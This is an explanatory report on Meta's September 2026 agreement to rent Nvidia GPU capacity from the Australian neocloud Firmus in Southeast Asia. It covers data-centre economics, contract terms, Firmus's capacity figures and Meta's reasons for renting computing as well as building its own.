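# Meta's September 2026 agreement with Firmus for AI computing in Southeast Asia

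## What does it mean to rent AI computing, and who is Firmus?

In September 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to rent computing for artificial intelligence from Firmus, an Australian company, at Firmus's data centres in Southeast Asia. Firmus announced the agreement on 29 September. According to CNA's *Meta taps Australia's Firmus for AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia*, the agreement gives Meta contracted capacity with options for more, and adds to the machines Meta already uses at a Firmus site in Melbourne. Neither company published a price. Two later events put delivery in doubt. According to HeadTopics' *Firmus faces $450,000 daily debt as Nvidia return offers possible rescue*, a digest of press reports, Firmus withdrew a share sale on 9 October that was to pay for much of its building programme, and in late November the United States restricted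 shipments of AI chips to several countries in the region.

### Chips, racks and megawatts

Meta rents the use of graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations at the same time. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images on screens, but the design also suits AI. Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time.

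The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so manufacturers wire many GPUs together in a rack, a metal cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Meta's racks in Melbourne are GB300 NVL72s, each with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, designed them. Supermicro assembles these racks, and its datasheet, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), lists a width of 60 centimetres and an operating power of 132 to 140 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes draw on average. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so liquid runs through the rack to carry it away. A very large data centre (one gigawatt, or about 7,000 such racks) would overheat within minutes if its cooling stopped, according to The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?*.

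In March 2026 Firmus signed a contract for about 18,400 GB300 GPUs in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). At 72 GPUs per rack, the order comes to about 256 racks, which need 34 to 36 megawatts at 132 to 140 kilowatts each. The commentator Sean (2026), in *What Does Firmus Do?*, puts the Melbourne site at 42 megawatts. The difference presumably goes to storage, network equipment and cooling, or is spare capacity.

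The industry measures sites in megawatts because chips change every year or two, while the electricity connection stays. Power per rack also keeps rising, so a hall that holds 256 racks of one generation may hold far fewer of the next. Power is often the hardest part to get, too. A company can wait years for a grid connection, and *Why AI companies suddenly want bitcoin miners* (Muchena, 2026) gives this as the reason for the sudden interest in firms that already have one. Construction costs also depend on megawatts. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, assumes A$15–20 million per megawatt in Australia, and such figures normally leave out the chips. Megawatts do not measure computing, however. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity, so two 40-megawatt sites can differ a lot in value to a customer.

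A megawatt figure can refer either to the power that reaches the computers, called the IT load, or to everything the site draws, including cooling and lighting. Dividing the site's total power by its IT load gives its power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The Sydney Morning Herald's *From Jail to the C-Suite* (2026) puts the world average at about 1.5, and at about 1.2 for the hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data centre operations, such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. At a PUE of 1.5, an IT load of 100 megawatts needs 150 from the grid. At 1.1, the maximum Firmus says its new sites will have, it needs 110. Firmus has also advertised 1.03, which it told the newspaper was a single measurement from a 2021 installation in Tasmania. Headline totals tend not to specify whether they refer to IT load or total power, so comparisons between companies are rough.

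### Three ways to get computing

An AI developer that needs a few hundred racks can buy them and build a data centre, buy them and rent space in one, or rent racks that another company has bought. These options differ most in who loses money as the chips become outdated, which happens quickly. Nvidia advertises up to 50 times the output from a data centre full of GB300 racks compared with one full of its Hopper chips, which were the best on the market in 2023. This is a marketing claim about the maximum gain, but even a small fraction of it would lower the rent customers will pay for Hopper chips.

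In the simplest case, the developer owns everything. It pays for the land, the building, the power connection and the chips, and it bears the loss when the chips lose value. Meta gets much of its computing this way, but it doesn't fully own every campus it develops. For Hyperion, a campus it is developing in Louisiana, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and it will lease the finished buildings back from the venture.

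A developer that does not want to build a data centre can rent space and power for its own chips. This is called colocation, and in Australia NextDC and AirTrunk are among the companies that offer it. The landlord supplies the hall, the electricity and usually the cooling, and the tenant brings the racks. Sharon AI, a local rival of Firmus, put 1,024 Blackwell Ultra GPUs into NextDC's buildings this way, The Sydney Morning Herald reported. NextDC bears the risk that the hall stands empty, while the tenant bears the risk that its chips go out of date.

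The remaining choice is to rent the chips themselves, as Meta does with Firmus. A company that buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing, mostly to AI developers, is called a neocloud. During a contract, the customer's rent covers some or all of the chips' loss of value, depending on the price. After the contract ends, the neocloud still owns the chips, so it gains or loses depending on how much they can still earn. The *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, gives an average contract length of about five years. CoreWeave also expects older generations of chips to keep working alongside new ones, though it has a financial interest in that outcome because it owns the older chips.

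A single data centre can involve more than one of these arrangements, as the one in Melbourne does. CDC Data Centres, an Australian landlord, owns the building and leases space in it to Firmus. CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, told The Sydney Morning Herald that CDC provides the shell and the power systems, and Firmus installs its own cooling. Meta rents the GPUs from Firmus, which has to pay CDC for the hall whether or not it is earning money from the racks. CoreWeave works the same way at some sites. It put its first Blackwell Ultra racks into one of the hosting company Switch's buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*.

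### What the customer signs

Neoclouds sell computing by the hour, but large customers usually reserve it for years under take-or-pay contracts. These require the customer to pay for all the capacity it reserves, even if it uses only part of it. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity this way, and Sean describes Firmus's contracts in the same terms.

The clause helps a neocloud borrow money. GPUs are expensive and a young company rarely has the cash to buy them, so it takes out a loan, and the lender wants to know where the repayments will come from. A promise from Meta or Microsoft to pay a fixed sum for five years reassures the lender, so the neocloud is in effect borrowing on its customer's credit. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lenders to such projects rely on long take-or-pay contracts with creditworthy customers and on the GPUs themselves, which they can seize.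 Firmus has also borrowed in this way.

Take-or-pay protects a neocloud when a customer no longer wants the capacity, but it helps much less when the neocloud has not finished building. CoreWeave's contract terms start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity. Under the second kind of contract, the customer owes no rent on a data center that is still being built. Renting spares the customer the risk of owning old chips but exposes it to the risk that new ones arrive late or never.

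Reports on Firmus also use the word "offtake", which comes from mining and energy. An offtake agreement is a customer's commitment to buy what a project will produce, and lenders look for one before they finance the project. Such an agreement can include a take-or-pay term, which makes the commitment much harder to back out of. For the 360-megawatt campus that Firmus plans on the Indonesian island of Batam, TNW's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company’s Malaysian data centres* gives an expected offtake of US$25–30 billion over six years. If customers take the whole campus, that is US$12–14 million a year for each megawatt. One year's rent would then be about as much as Allens estimates for constructing the building in Australia, because the rent also has to pay for the chips.

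That figure is only an expectation, and capacity figures need similar care. Contracted capacity is the computing power that customers have signed for, whether or not anybody has built it. Operating capacity is the part that is built and running. On 8 September 2026 Firmus (2026) announced that its contracted capacity had passed 900 megawatts. A month later, *Nvidia-backed Firmus IPO being pulled sends AI funding warning* in The Straits Times reported that investor documents seen by Bloomberg gave a total of 912 megawatts, of which 46, or five per cent, existed.

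Gaps like this are common in the business, though they are seldom this wide. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 850 megawatts running and about 3,100 under contract. Its contracted figure covers electricity it had secured for itself, while Firmus's covers computing that customers had agreed to rent, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. Iren, another neocloud, is a closer parallel, and Muchena uses it to show the gap in money. Iren reported contracts worth about US$3.1 billion a year when its AI business was earning at a rate of about US$134 million a year. No one doubts that Iren's customers, which include Microsoft, can pay, but they will not do so until the machines are running.

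### From bitcoin to AI

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 as a bitcoin miner. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to earn new units of the cryptocurrency, and their main concerns are the price of electricity and the heat the computers produce. The founders had a method of cooling computers with liquid, which they hoped would make mining cheaper. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that none of the three was an engineer. Curtis was a former investment banker who had been convicted of insider trading in 2016 and served a prison sentence. Rosenfield, his cousin, had run a lingerie company, and Levee had worked in the resources sector.

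Hayden Beamish, a fund manager who invested in Firmus in 2021 and sold in August 2023, remembers "a bitcoin miner with a stretched balance sheet" and no workable business, according to Finance News Network's *Australian CIO Cautions on Firmus Valuation*. After the bitcoin price fell, the company began using its cooling technology in AI data centres. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) dates the change to 2024, but it must have begun earlier, because the company's own timeline, in Firmus' *Founded to rethink how AI infrastructure is built, deployed and run*, has an AI computing service going live in Singapore in 2023. The timeline doesn't mention bitcoin. Firmus says instead that in 2019 it was already designing systems for more than a thousand GPUs. Both accounts can be true, since a cooling system works in much the same way whatever the chips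 are calculating.

Many bitcoin miners, including Iren, have made the same switch. According to Muchena, most of them could offer large sites with a working grid connection, which an AI company could fill with GPUs straight away. Firmus seems different. It kept mainly its cooling technology from its mining years, and it leases the buildings that house both of its current data centres, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand*. By Sean's figures, Melbourne accounts for 42 of the 46 megawatts, which leaves about four for Singapore. Firmus aims to open five more sites, in Australia, Indonesia and Malaysia, within two years of September 2026.

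Firmus, like Nvidia, uses the name AI factories for these sites, which are data centres built around AI chips. They house the HyperCube, a liquid-cooled data hall that Firmus makes in sections in New South Wales and assembles on site. Its named customers are Meta and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company gives Sydney as its headquarters, though newspapers have also placed it in Singapore and in Tasmania. Its revenue in the year to June 2026 was US$51 million, which is very little for a company with Meta and OpenAI as customers.

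Nvidia is Firmus's chip supplier, shareholder and technical partner. It owns roughly 7 per cent of the company, according to HeadTopics, and has also made financial commitments to it. Nvidia lists Firmus among its "AI Clouds", and Firmus builds to DSX, Nvidia's reference design and software for a whole AI data centre. The shareholding is some evidence of the quality of Firmus's technology, and investors have often treated it as an endorsement. But Nvidia has invested in dozens of similar companies, including CoreWeave, and nearly all of them spend the money they raise on Nvidia chips.

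## What did Meta and Firmus agree, and what was left undisclosed?

Almost everything public about the agreement comes from a few sentences that Firmus released on 29 September and Reuters summarised. According to the version CNA published, Firmus has signed "agreements" with Meta for GPU capacity at its data centres in Southeast Asia. Firmus will provide contracted capacity, with options to expand, built on Nvidia's DSX platform, and Meta will use it for AI research, model development and training.

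The plural "agreements" probably means little, because large customers often sign one framework contract with the general terms and then a separate order for each block of machines. The same report also calls it "the deal". The missing signing date matters more. Firmus could have signed days or months before the announcement, and the timing affects any estimate of the deal's size.

### Commitments and options

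Meta has promised to rent the contracted capacity, presumably on Firmus's usual take-or-pay terms. The expansion option gives Meta the right to more capacity if it asks, normally by a certain date and often at a price fixed in advance. If it never asks, it owes nothing beyond any fee it paid for the option.

Firmus's forecast for Batam implies revenue of US$12–14 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, in a hypothetical deal where Meta committed to 50 megawatts and took options on another 100, Firmus could expect US$600–700 million a year from the commitment. The options would add US$1.2–1.4 billion a year, but only if Meta used them. Meta would probably use them if rents had risen, and let them lapse if it could rent similar chips more cheaply elsewhere.

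Options are useful to Meta but awkward for Firmus, which may have to reserve land and grid power for an order that never comes. Lenders will not advance much money against an order that Meta might not place. "Option" can also mean something weaker, such as a right of first refusal on capacity that Firmus has not yet planned. Firmus has not said which kind Meta holds.

### The platform and the purpose

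The chips will be Nvidia's, since DSX is Nvidia's own design, but the announcement did not specify which generation. Three weeks earlier, Firmus had named Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for OpenAI's capacity in Malaysia.

Firmus mentioned only research, development and training as Meta's uses for the computing capacity, which suggests that Meta did not choose Southeast Asia mainly to be near its users there. Distance from users adds delay when a model answers their questions, but it makes little difference to training. The same machines can do both jobs, however, and Meta may be free to switch. OpenAI, by contrast, said that its Malaysian capacity would help it serve demand for its products in the region and elsewhere.

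In *Meta強化亞太AI基礎建設 東南亞資料中心搶租Firmus算力*, the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026) reports statements by executives from both companies. Gaya Nagarajan, Meta's vice-president of engineering and infrastructure, described Firmus as a long-term strategic partner in the Asia-Pacific and linked the computing to "personal superintelligence", Meta's name for the extremely capable AI it wants to give each user. Tim Rosenfield of Firmus said the company's sites were big enough for Meta's work, but neither executive gave any figures.

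### What the companies left out

Firmus and Meta did not publish the price, the length of the contract, the megawatts, the number of chips, the sites or the start date. Firmus was not listed on a stock exchange, so it did not have a listed company's duty to tell the market about a large contract. A final prospectus might have contained more detail, but Firmus withdrew its share sale while the prospectus was still a draft.

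The contract's price and length determine how much Meta owes, and so how much Firmus can borrow against the contract. A six-year contract would probably cover most of the chips' useful life, but after a two-year contract Firmus would have to find another customer for chips that are no longer the newest.

A figure in megawatts would show how much of a site Meta will occupy, and the number and generation of the chips would show how much computing it will get. *Southgate Melbourne* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, estimates that the 18,400 GPUs at Firmus's Melbourne site need 41 megawatts of IT power, or about 450 GPUs per megawatt. Firmus's plan for Batam, with up to 170,000 GPUs on 360 megawatts, comes to about 470 per megawatt. If Firmus had disclosed either the power or the number of GPUs, readers could therefore have roughly estimated the other.

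The sites matter because "Southeast Asia" covers several countries with different power grids, laws and treatment under American export rules. 方 reported that Meta's capacity would be in new data centres, which would rule out Firmus's small existing one in Singapore and leave Indonesia and Malaysia.

A new site would also mean a wait. Firmus hopes to open its new sites within two years of September 2026, and CNA's *Australia's Firmus Technologies strikes AI access deal with Nvidia* gave early 2027 to early 2028 as the delivery period for the Batam chips. Meta is therefore very unlikely to have machines at a new site before 2027, and Firmus will probably get no rent for them until then. Neither company has said what happens if Firmus is late. Customers often negotiate a right to cancel after a long delay, and that right could matter more than the price here because Firmus has built so little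 of what it has promised.

### Was Meta the unnamed customer in Melbourne?

More is known about Meta's earlier arrangement with Firmus in Melbourne, although for months Firmus would not name the customer. The site is part of Project Southgate, Firmus's plan for AI factories across Australia. In October 2025, Firmus extended the project from Tasmania to the mainland, with CDC Data Centres as its landlord (Firmus, 2025). According to *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (NZX, 2025), a notice to the New Zealand stock exchange, CDC had set aside about 40 megawatts in Melbourne for the first stage. Startup Daily reported that 18,500 GB300 GPUs would go there.

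On 9 February 2026, the columnist Macdonald (2026) wrote in The Australian Financial Review that Firmus was "close to securing Meta as its big customer". In the article, *Australian AI Firm Firmus Secures $14 Billion Blackstone Funding, Nvidia Chips*, Macdonald added that Firmus was expecting A$2 billion worth of computers within six weeks.

Three weeks later, on 2 March, Firmus (2026) announced the Melbourne contract for about 18,400 GPUs. It described the contract as a long-term, multi-billion dollar commitment and the customer as "a leading global technology company". This was Project Southgate's second large customer, and the announcement did not name the first either. Reporters linked the contract to Meta the same day. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 noted in *AI 新創 Firmus 上市前獲大單* that The Australian Financial Review had already reported late-stage talks between Meta and Firmus.

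Firmus said in the September announcement that Meta already had GB300 NVL72 racks in Melbourne. These racks use Blackwell Ultra chips, and Firmus described them as the largest deployment of those chips in the Southern Hemisphere. CNA's report does not link the racks to the March contract.

But the March order was probably for Meta, because it took 18,400 of the 18,500 GPUs planned for the site. If another company had signed for them, only about 100 would have been left for Meta, and its deployment could not have been the largest in the hemisphere. The A$2 billion of computers that Macdonald mentioned is also consistent with an order for nearly the whole site. It was worth about US$1.4 billion, and Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole Melbourne site at US$1.6 billion. Sean, writing in November, also says the Melbourne hall serves Meta, though this may be an inference from the same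 facts.

Nvidia, also a leading global technology company, could still in principle have signed the March contract and passed the machines on to Meta. It planned to offer DGX Cloud, its own computing service, from the Melbourne site, according to w.media's *Firmus partners CDC on Southgate to scale to 1.6 GW*. However, the headline of Firmus's announcement calls the customer "hyperscale", which fits Meta much better.

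The site may also hold more chips than Firmus has announced. Epoch AI counted 53 chillers on the roof in satellite images from May 2026, up from 30 in October 2025, and considers that more than enough to cool 18,400 GPUs. Meta could be using a second, undisclosed batch of racks, although Epoch AI found no public confirmation of one. It seems about 95 per cent likely that Meta was the March customer.

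The Melbourne contract is then the only one between Meta and Firmus whose size is public. At the rent Firmus expects in Batam, 41 megawatts would earn about half a billion US dollars a year, so a contract of about five years would match the "multi-billion" description. But Firmus booked only US$1,327 of revenue in Australia in the year to June 2026, according to a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that Sean cites. Epoch AI estimates that the Melbourne site began running in August.

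### How large is the Southeast Asian contract?

When Firmus announced its contract with Meta in September, it did not disclose the size. In March it had published the size of an order without naming the customer. One way to estimate the size of the Meta contract is from Firmus's total contracted capacity, which was already above 900 megawatts on 8 September, three weeks before the Meta announcement, and was listed as 912 megawatts in investor documents reported in October. If the Meta contract was the only change in between, it was for less than 12 megawatts.

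Twelve megawatts would power roughly 5,500 GPUs, less than a third of the number in Melbourne. Meta could have started with a contract that small and taken large options for more, which presumably would not count as contracted capacity. But it would be a strange basis for a long-term strategic partnership, and companies that train large models usually want as many GPUs as possible in one place.

More likely, Firmus had already counted Meta's capacity by 8 September. According to a broker's summary that Sean cites, Firmus is building or planning about 865 megawatts on top of the 46 it runs. The total of about 911 is close to the 900 megawatts under contract, so customers had apparently signed for nearly everything Firmus had built or planned. Firmus does not seem to have added a site for Meta afterwards, since it listed seven on 8 September and The Business Times gave the same count in October.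 Unless Firmus enlarged a site without announcing it, or another customer gave up capacity, Meta's share was either very small or already part of the 900 megawatts.

The value of the contracts also suggests that Firmus had rented out nearly all of its planned capacity. According to Sean, the offer document for the share sale reportedly claimed contracts worth US$72.8 billion. Spread over 912 megawatts and six years, this is about US$13.3 million a year per megawatt, within the range for Batam. The six-year period comes from Firmus's Batam forecast, and its other contracts may be shorter or longer, so the match could be a coincidence.

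Firmus had also relied on unnamed customers in June, when it announced the Batam campus and based its revenue forecast on "customer commitments", according to TelecomTV's *Firmus to build 170,000 GPU AI factory campus with NVIDIA*. Meta may have been one of those customers. But Rosenfield told Reuters that the plan would help "up and comers" compete with large companies that have great credit ratings, and Meta is one of those large companies. The June forecast is therefore only weak evidence that Meta had already signed.

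Even if the contract was months old, Firmus had a good reason to name Meta in late September because it was trying to sell shares. TNW had reported on 8 September that investor meetings would begin the following week.

The two totals may also not be comparable. The Straits Times published the 912 figure in October, but the underlying documents may date from before Firmus added Meta. Firmus's September total covered what customers had signed for, while the broker's 911 covered what Firmus had built or planned, whether or not anybody had rented it. One figure may also refer to IT load and the other to total power. At a PUE of 1.1, Firmus's maximum for its new sites, that alone changes a 900-megawatt total by more than 80 megawatts, which could easily account for a difference of 12.

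Firmus's dollar totals vary even more. In April its investor presentation gave a revenue pipeline of US$9.1 billion, nearly 90 per cent of it from two customers (Thompson, Sood and Rapaport, 2026, *Firmus Talks Up Data Centre Sale-and-Leasebacks in IPO Pitch*). In the directors' letter in Firmus's annual accounts, Sean found US$19.4 billion of future contracts with big technology firms, about a quarter of the sum in the offer document. New contracts must explain part of the growth since April, but Firmus probably also counted different things in different documents.

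The 12-megawatt limit does not apply if Firmus had already counted Meta's capacity or if the totals are not comparable. In that case, the limit is the capacity of the planned sites, which total about 865 megawatts. At least 84 of those are in Tasmania, leaving at most about 780 for the Indonesian and Malaysian sites combined, and OpenAI has signed for an unknown share of the Malaysian capacity. Meta's commitment could therefore be anything from a few megawatts to several hundred, or from a few thousand GPUs to well over 100,000.

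## Why does Meta rent computing as well as building its own?

In October 2025, well before the Southeast Asian deal, Meta told investors that its computing needs had grown even since the previous quarter's forecast, and that it would meet them both by building and by signing contracts with cloud companies (Meta, 2025). It has since done a great deal of both.

### What Meta spends and what it has promised to spend

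Meta's capital expenditures were US$34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Most such spending now goes on data centres, servers, chips and network equipment. Meta expects to spend US$135–145 billion over the year, nearly double the 2025 figure, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. It had spent about US$86 billion by the end of September, so reaching the bottom of that range would take another US$49 billion in the last three months.

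Those figures leave out most of what Meta pays for rented GPUs. Meta counts the price of a rack it buys as capital spending, but it records rent as a running cost over the length of the contract. The notes to Meta's accounts are a better guide to its rentals because they list payments that Meta has promised but not yet made.

| US$ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
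| Leases that have not started | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Other contracts that Meta cannot cancel | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |

The March figures are from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the June figures from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, and the September figures from Bloomberg, as reported in Delo.ua's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту*. Both kinds of commitment nearly doubled in six months. The US$825 billion in the Delo.ua headline is the total of the September column plus US$14.7 billion that Meta may have to pay, depending on a supplier's other sales.

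The leases are mainly for data centres and colocation space, so another company often owns the building even when Meta runs its own chips. They start at various dates up to 2036 and last up to 30 years. Under accounting rules, such a lease stays off the balance sheet until the building is ready. StartupCafe's *Companiile mari de tehnologie își asumă obligaţii de peste 1.000 miliarde dolari*, which relays Reuters figures, puts these off-balance-sheet leases at about US$1.09 trillion in total for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google's parent company. That is almost four times the lease debt already on their balance sheets.

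Cloud rentals make up much of the US$454.5 billion in other contracts, but the total also includes orders for servers, electricity and parts for consumer devices, and Meta does not publish the split. Some of these orders will also count as capital spending when the goods arrive, so adding the total to future capital budgets would count those orders twice. The September total should include the Firmus contract, which Firmus announced the day before the quarter ended, but Meta does not list its suppliers.

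### CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe

Meta's other rentals are better documented than the one in Southeast Asia, but only CoreWeave and Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, have published prices. Meta also has large computing deals with Google and Oracle.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Length | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to US$14.2 billion | To December 2031 | GB300 |
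| Nebius | March 2026 | US$12 billion, plus up to US$15 billion | Five years | Vera Rubin for the US$12 billion part |
| Crusoe | June 2026 (reported) | About 1.6 gigawatts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Firmus, Melbourne | March 2026 (customer unnamed) | About 41 megawatts | "Long-term" | GB300 |
| Firmus, Southeast Asia | September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nvidia, generation undisclosed |

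Some of these sizes are in dollars and others in megawatts. Firmus expects rent of US$12–14 million a year per megawatt in Batam, which allows a rough comparison. At that rate, the CoreWeave contract and the committed part of the Nebius contract would each pay for 160–200 megawatts, four or five times the size of the Melbourne site. The real figures may differ because CoreWeave and Nebius may charge more or less than Firmus.

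Crusoe, an American data centre developer, would supply far more. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Reportedly Locks Down A New Data Center Deal With Crusoe*, which cites Bloomberg, Meta will buy computing capacity at Childress in Texas and Warrenton in Missouri. At Firmus's rate, the rent would be around US$20 billion a year if Crusoe supplies the chips as well as the buildings, and much lower if Meta brings its own chips. The report gave no price or delivery date.

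The Nebius contract has two parts. In the first, Meta pays US$12 billion for capacity that Nebius reserves for it. The second, worth up to US$15 billion, covers clusters that Nebius intends to rent to other customers, and Meta must buy any of that capacity Nebius cannot sell to them. If Nebius built a cluster that could earn US$3 billion a year and found other customers for two-thirds of it, Meta would owe US$1 billion a year for the rest. Meta could therefore pay between US$12 billion and US$27 billion over the whole contract, depending on how much Nebius sells to other customers.

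Meta lists an obligation of this kind in its March accounts, for up to US$14.72 billion over five years, less whatever the provider sells to others. It does not name the provider, but the date, length and amount all match its deal with Nebius. The figure was still US$14.7 billion in September, but this is weak evidence about Nebius's sales because the clusters may not have been ready to sell.

Nebius decides whether Meta gets the US$15 billion of capacity, so calling it "optional" is a little misleading. Nebius can sell the capacity to others if rents rise, leaving Meta with none, but Meta has to buy whatever nobody else wants if rents fall. Expansion options like the ones Firmus announced normally let the customer choose. A lender would value Nebius's arrangement much more highly, since Meta has promised to pay for anything left over. Meta presumably got something in return, such as a lower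 price on the first US$12 billion, but neither company has said so.

### Does renting get Meta computing sooner?

The clearest reason Meta has given for renting is speed. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that much of Meta's capital spending was for capacity that would open in 2027 or later, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta’s latest results show diversification of datacentre capacity strategy*. Meta was signing cloud deals to get more capacity during 2026. Li added that renting is especially quick when the provider has already prepared a site.

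Melbourne fits this explanation very well. CDC had already set aside the power there, and the site was apparently running about five months after Firmus announced the contract, sooner than a company starting with undeveloped land could have managed.

The Southeast Asian deal fits this explanation less well, because Firmus is unlikely to have a new site ready before 2027, when Li expected Meta's own new capacity to start opening. Nebius also planned to begin supplying its committed part only in early 2027. Renting from Firmus could still be perhaps a year or two faster than starting a new Meta campus in September 2026, because Firmus already had sites and a chip order. A long delay at Firmus would eliminate that advantage.

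### Are power and chips too scarce for Meta to get on its own?

Meta may also rent because suppliers have chips that it can't easily buy. Firmus has access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028 for its Batam campus, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026). When chips are scarce, Nvidia has to divide them among its customers. It has a reason to supply neoclouds like Firmus, because it owns shares in many of them and would rather not depend on a few giant buyers. Meta can use the chips Nvidia allots to neoclouds by renting from them.

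It is not clear how much Meta needs this. The company is one of Nvidia's largest customers and designs its own chips, and there is no public sign that Nvidia has turned down its orders. Li said in January that the supply and price of servers, memory and storage kept changing Meta's plans, so parts shortages do affect it, but they affect neoclouds too.

Power is probably the tighter limit. Meta is buying 1.6 gigawatts from Crusoe, enough to supply about 1.2 million American homes by Asianet Newsable's conversion, while also developing very large campuses of its own. It would have less reason to do this if it could easily find enough sites with electricity. American and Chinese AI companies are now competing for power and data centre space in Asia as well, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*.

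Prices also point to a general shortage. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing for much more than Meta had paid (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*). Zuckerberg had an interest in telling investors that Meta's purchases had gained value, but the shares of Meta's suppliers would hardly have been worth so much if computing had been easy to find.

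### Does renting help Meta pay?

In the third quarter, Meta's operations brought in US$32.8 billion, US$2.1 billion less than its capital spending. In the second quarter, it had US$784 million left over after capital spending (Meta, 2026), and Roytburg puts the average for the eight quarters before that at about US$12 billion. Meta has also agreed to pay up to US$18.6 billion to settle a case with state attorneys general, and in October a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico US$25 billion.

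Renting lets Meta put off part of the cost. Building the Melbourne site itself would have required about US$1.6 billion before the first GPU ran, by Epoch AI's estimate. Renting it at Firmus's Batam rate would cost about half a billion dollars a year, or US$2.5–2.9 billion over five years. The US$0.9–1.3 billion above the upfront cost of building would have to cover electricity, staff, interest and Firmus's profit.

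This hardly matters to Meta for one site, since it spent US$1.6 billion on capital projects about every four days in the third quarter. The effect is much larger across all of its cloud contracts. But Meta can also spread its costs by borrowing, probably at a lower interest rate than Firmus pays. It issued US$24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter, and Li said it was deliberately using more debt for long-lived projects. Meta also plans to create a class of non-voting shares, partly so that it can raise capital.

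Renting GPUs lets Meta put off spending, but this looks more like a side benefit than the main reason for renting, and Meta has not given it as a reason. The delay will matter more if Meta's spending keeps growing faster than its income. Renting also lowers Meta's capital spending figure, which investors watch closely.

### Can Meta walk away if demand falls?

In October 2025 Li said that Meta wanted to keep as much long-term flexibility as possible. It would do this by preparing sites that it could fill quickly later and by forming partnerships that would give it "option value", according to Computer Weekly's *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers*. Firmus's expansion options match what Li described, since Meta can let them lapse if its AI products fail.

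Meta cannot back out of the capacity it has committed to rent. Its accounts list US$454.5 billion of contracts that it cannot cancel. On a five-year rental, it would be paying for the chips through nearly all of their most useful years, much as if it had bought them.

Renting gives Meta a shorter commitment to the building and the power supply. A data centre lease can last 30 years, while Meta can leave a rented cluster after five or six. Renting would therefore help if Meta came to doubt in 2032 that it needed the computing, but if demand collapsed in 2028, the Firmus contract would save it very little apart from the options. The Nebius contract would make things worse, because other customers would probably be cutting back at the same time and Meta would have to take the capacity they no longer wanted.

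### Why Southeast Asia?

Meta has not explained why it chose the region. A model does not have to be trained near its users, but Meta must send the training data to Malaysia or Indonesia and bring the finished model back. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would cross the Pacific in 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. Ten thousand terabytes of training data would take about 22 hours, which is short compared with the weeks or months that a training run lasts.

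Meta has plenty of cable capacity in the region, or soon will. It part-owns Bifrost, an undersea cable that links Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines to the United States. In October 2025 it announced Candle, an 8,000-kilometre cable that will join Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Meta expects to finish Candle in 2028, with a capacity of 570 terabits per second. The one-terabit link in the example would use less than 0.2% of that.

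These cables make Southeast Asia a practical place to train models, but they are weak evidence of why Meta chose the region. Meta planned them to carry traffic for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which have hundreds of millions of users there, and would have needed them even without the Firmus agreement.

Those users could become a reason later, if Meta uses the same GPUs to run models for them, but the gain in speed would be small. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a question takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel the roughly 14,000 kilometres from Singapore to California, and the answer takes as long to come back. A chatbot often takes several seconds to write its reply, so most people would not notice the difference. The delay would matter more in a spoken conversation. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, has 10 million users in the United States and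 Canada, and Meta has given no comparable figure for Asia.

Available sites are a more convincing reason. The Straits Times reported that Malaysia has the fastest-growing data centre market in Southeast Asia, and Firmus has said it will build at a scale few other companies in the region could offer. Meta probably also knew Firmus already from Melbourne, and may have wanted more capacity from a supplier it had tested, wherever that supplier was building next. If so, Firmus's timetable and power supply mattered more to Meta than the region did. Power may become harder to get, however, because Malaysia's new data centres have drawn scrutiny over their use of electricity and water.

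### Why rent computing while planning to sell it?

On 1 July 2026, three months before the Firmus announcement, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a business to sell its excess computing. According to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*, Meta was considering charging developers to use AI models running on its machines, or renting out the machines themselves, as CoreWeave does. Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that the idea was "definitely on the table".

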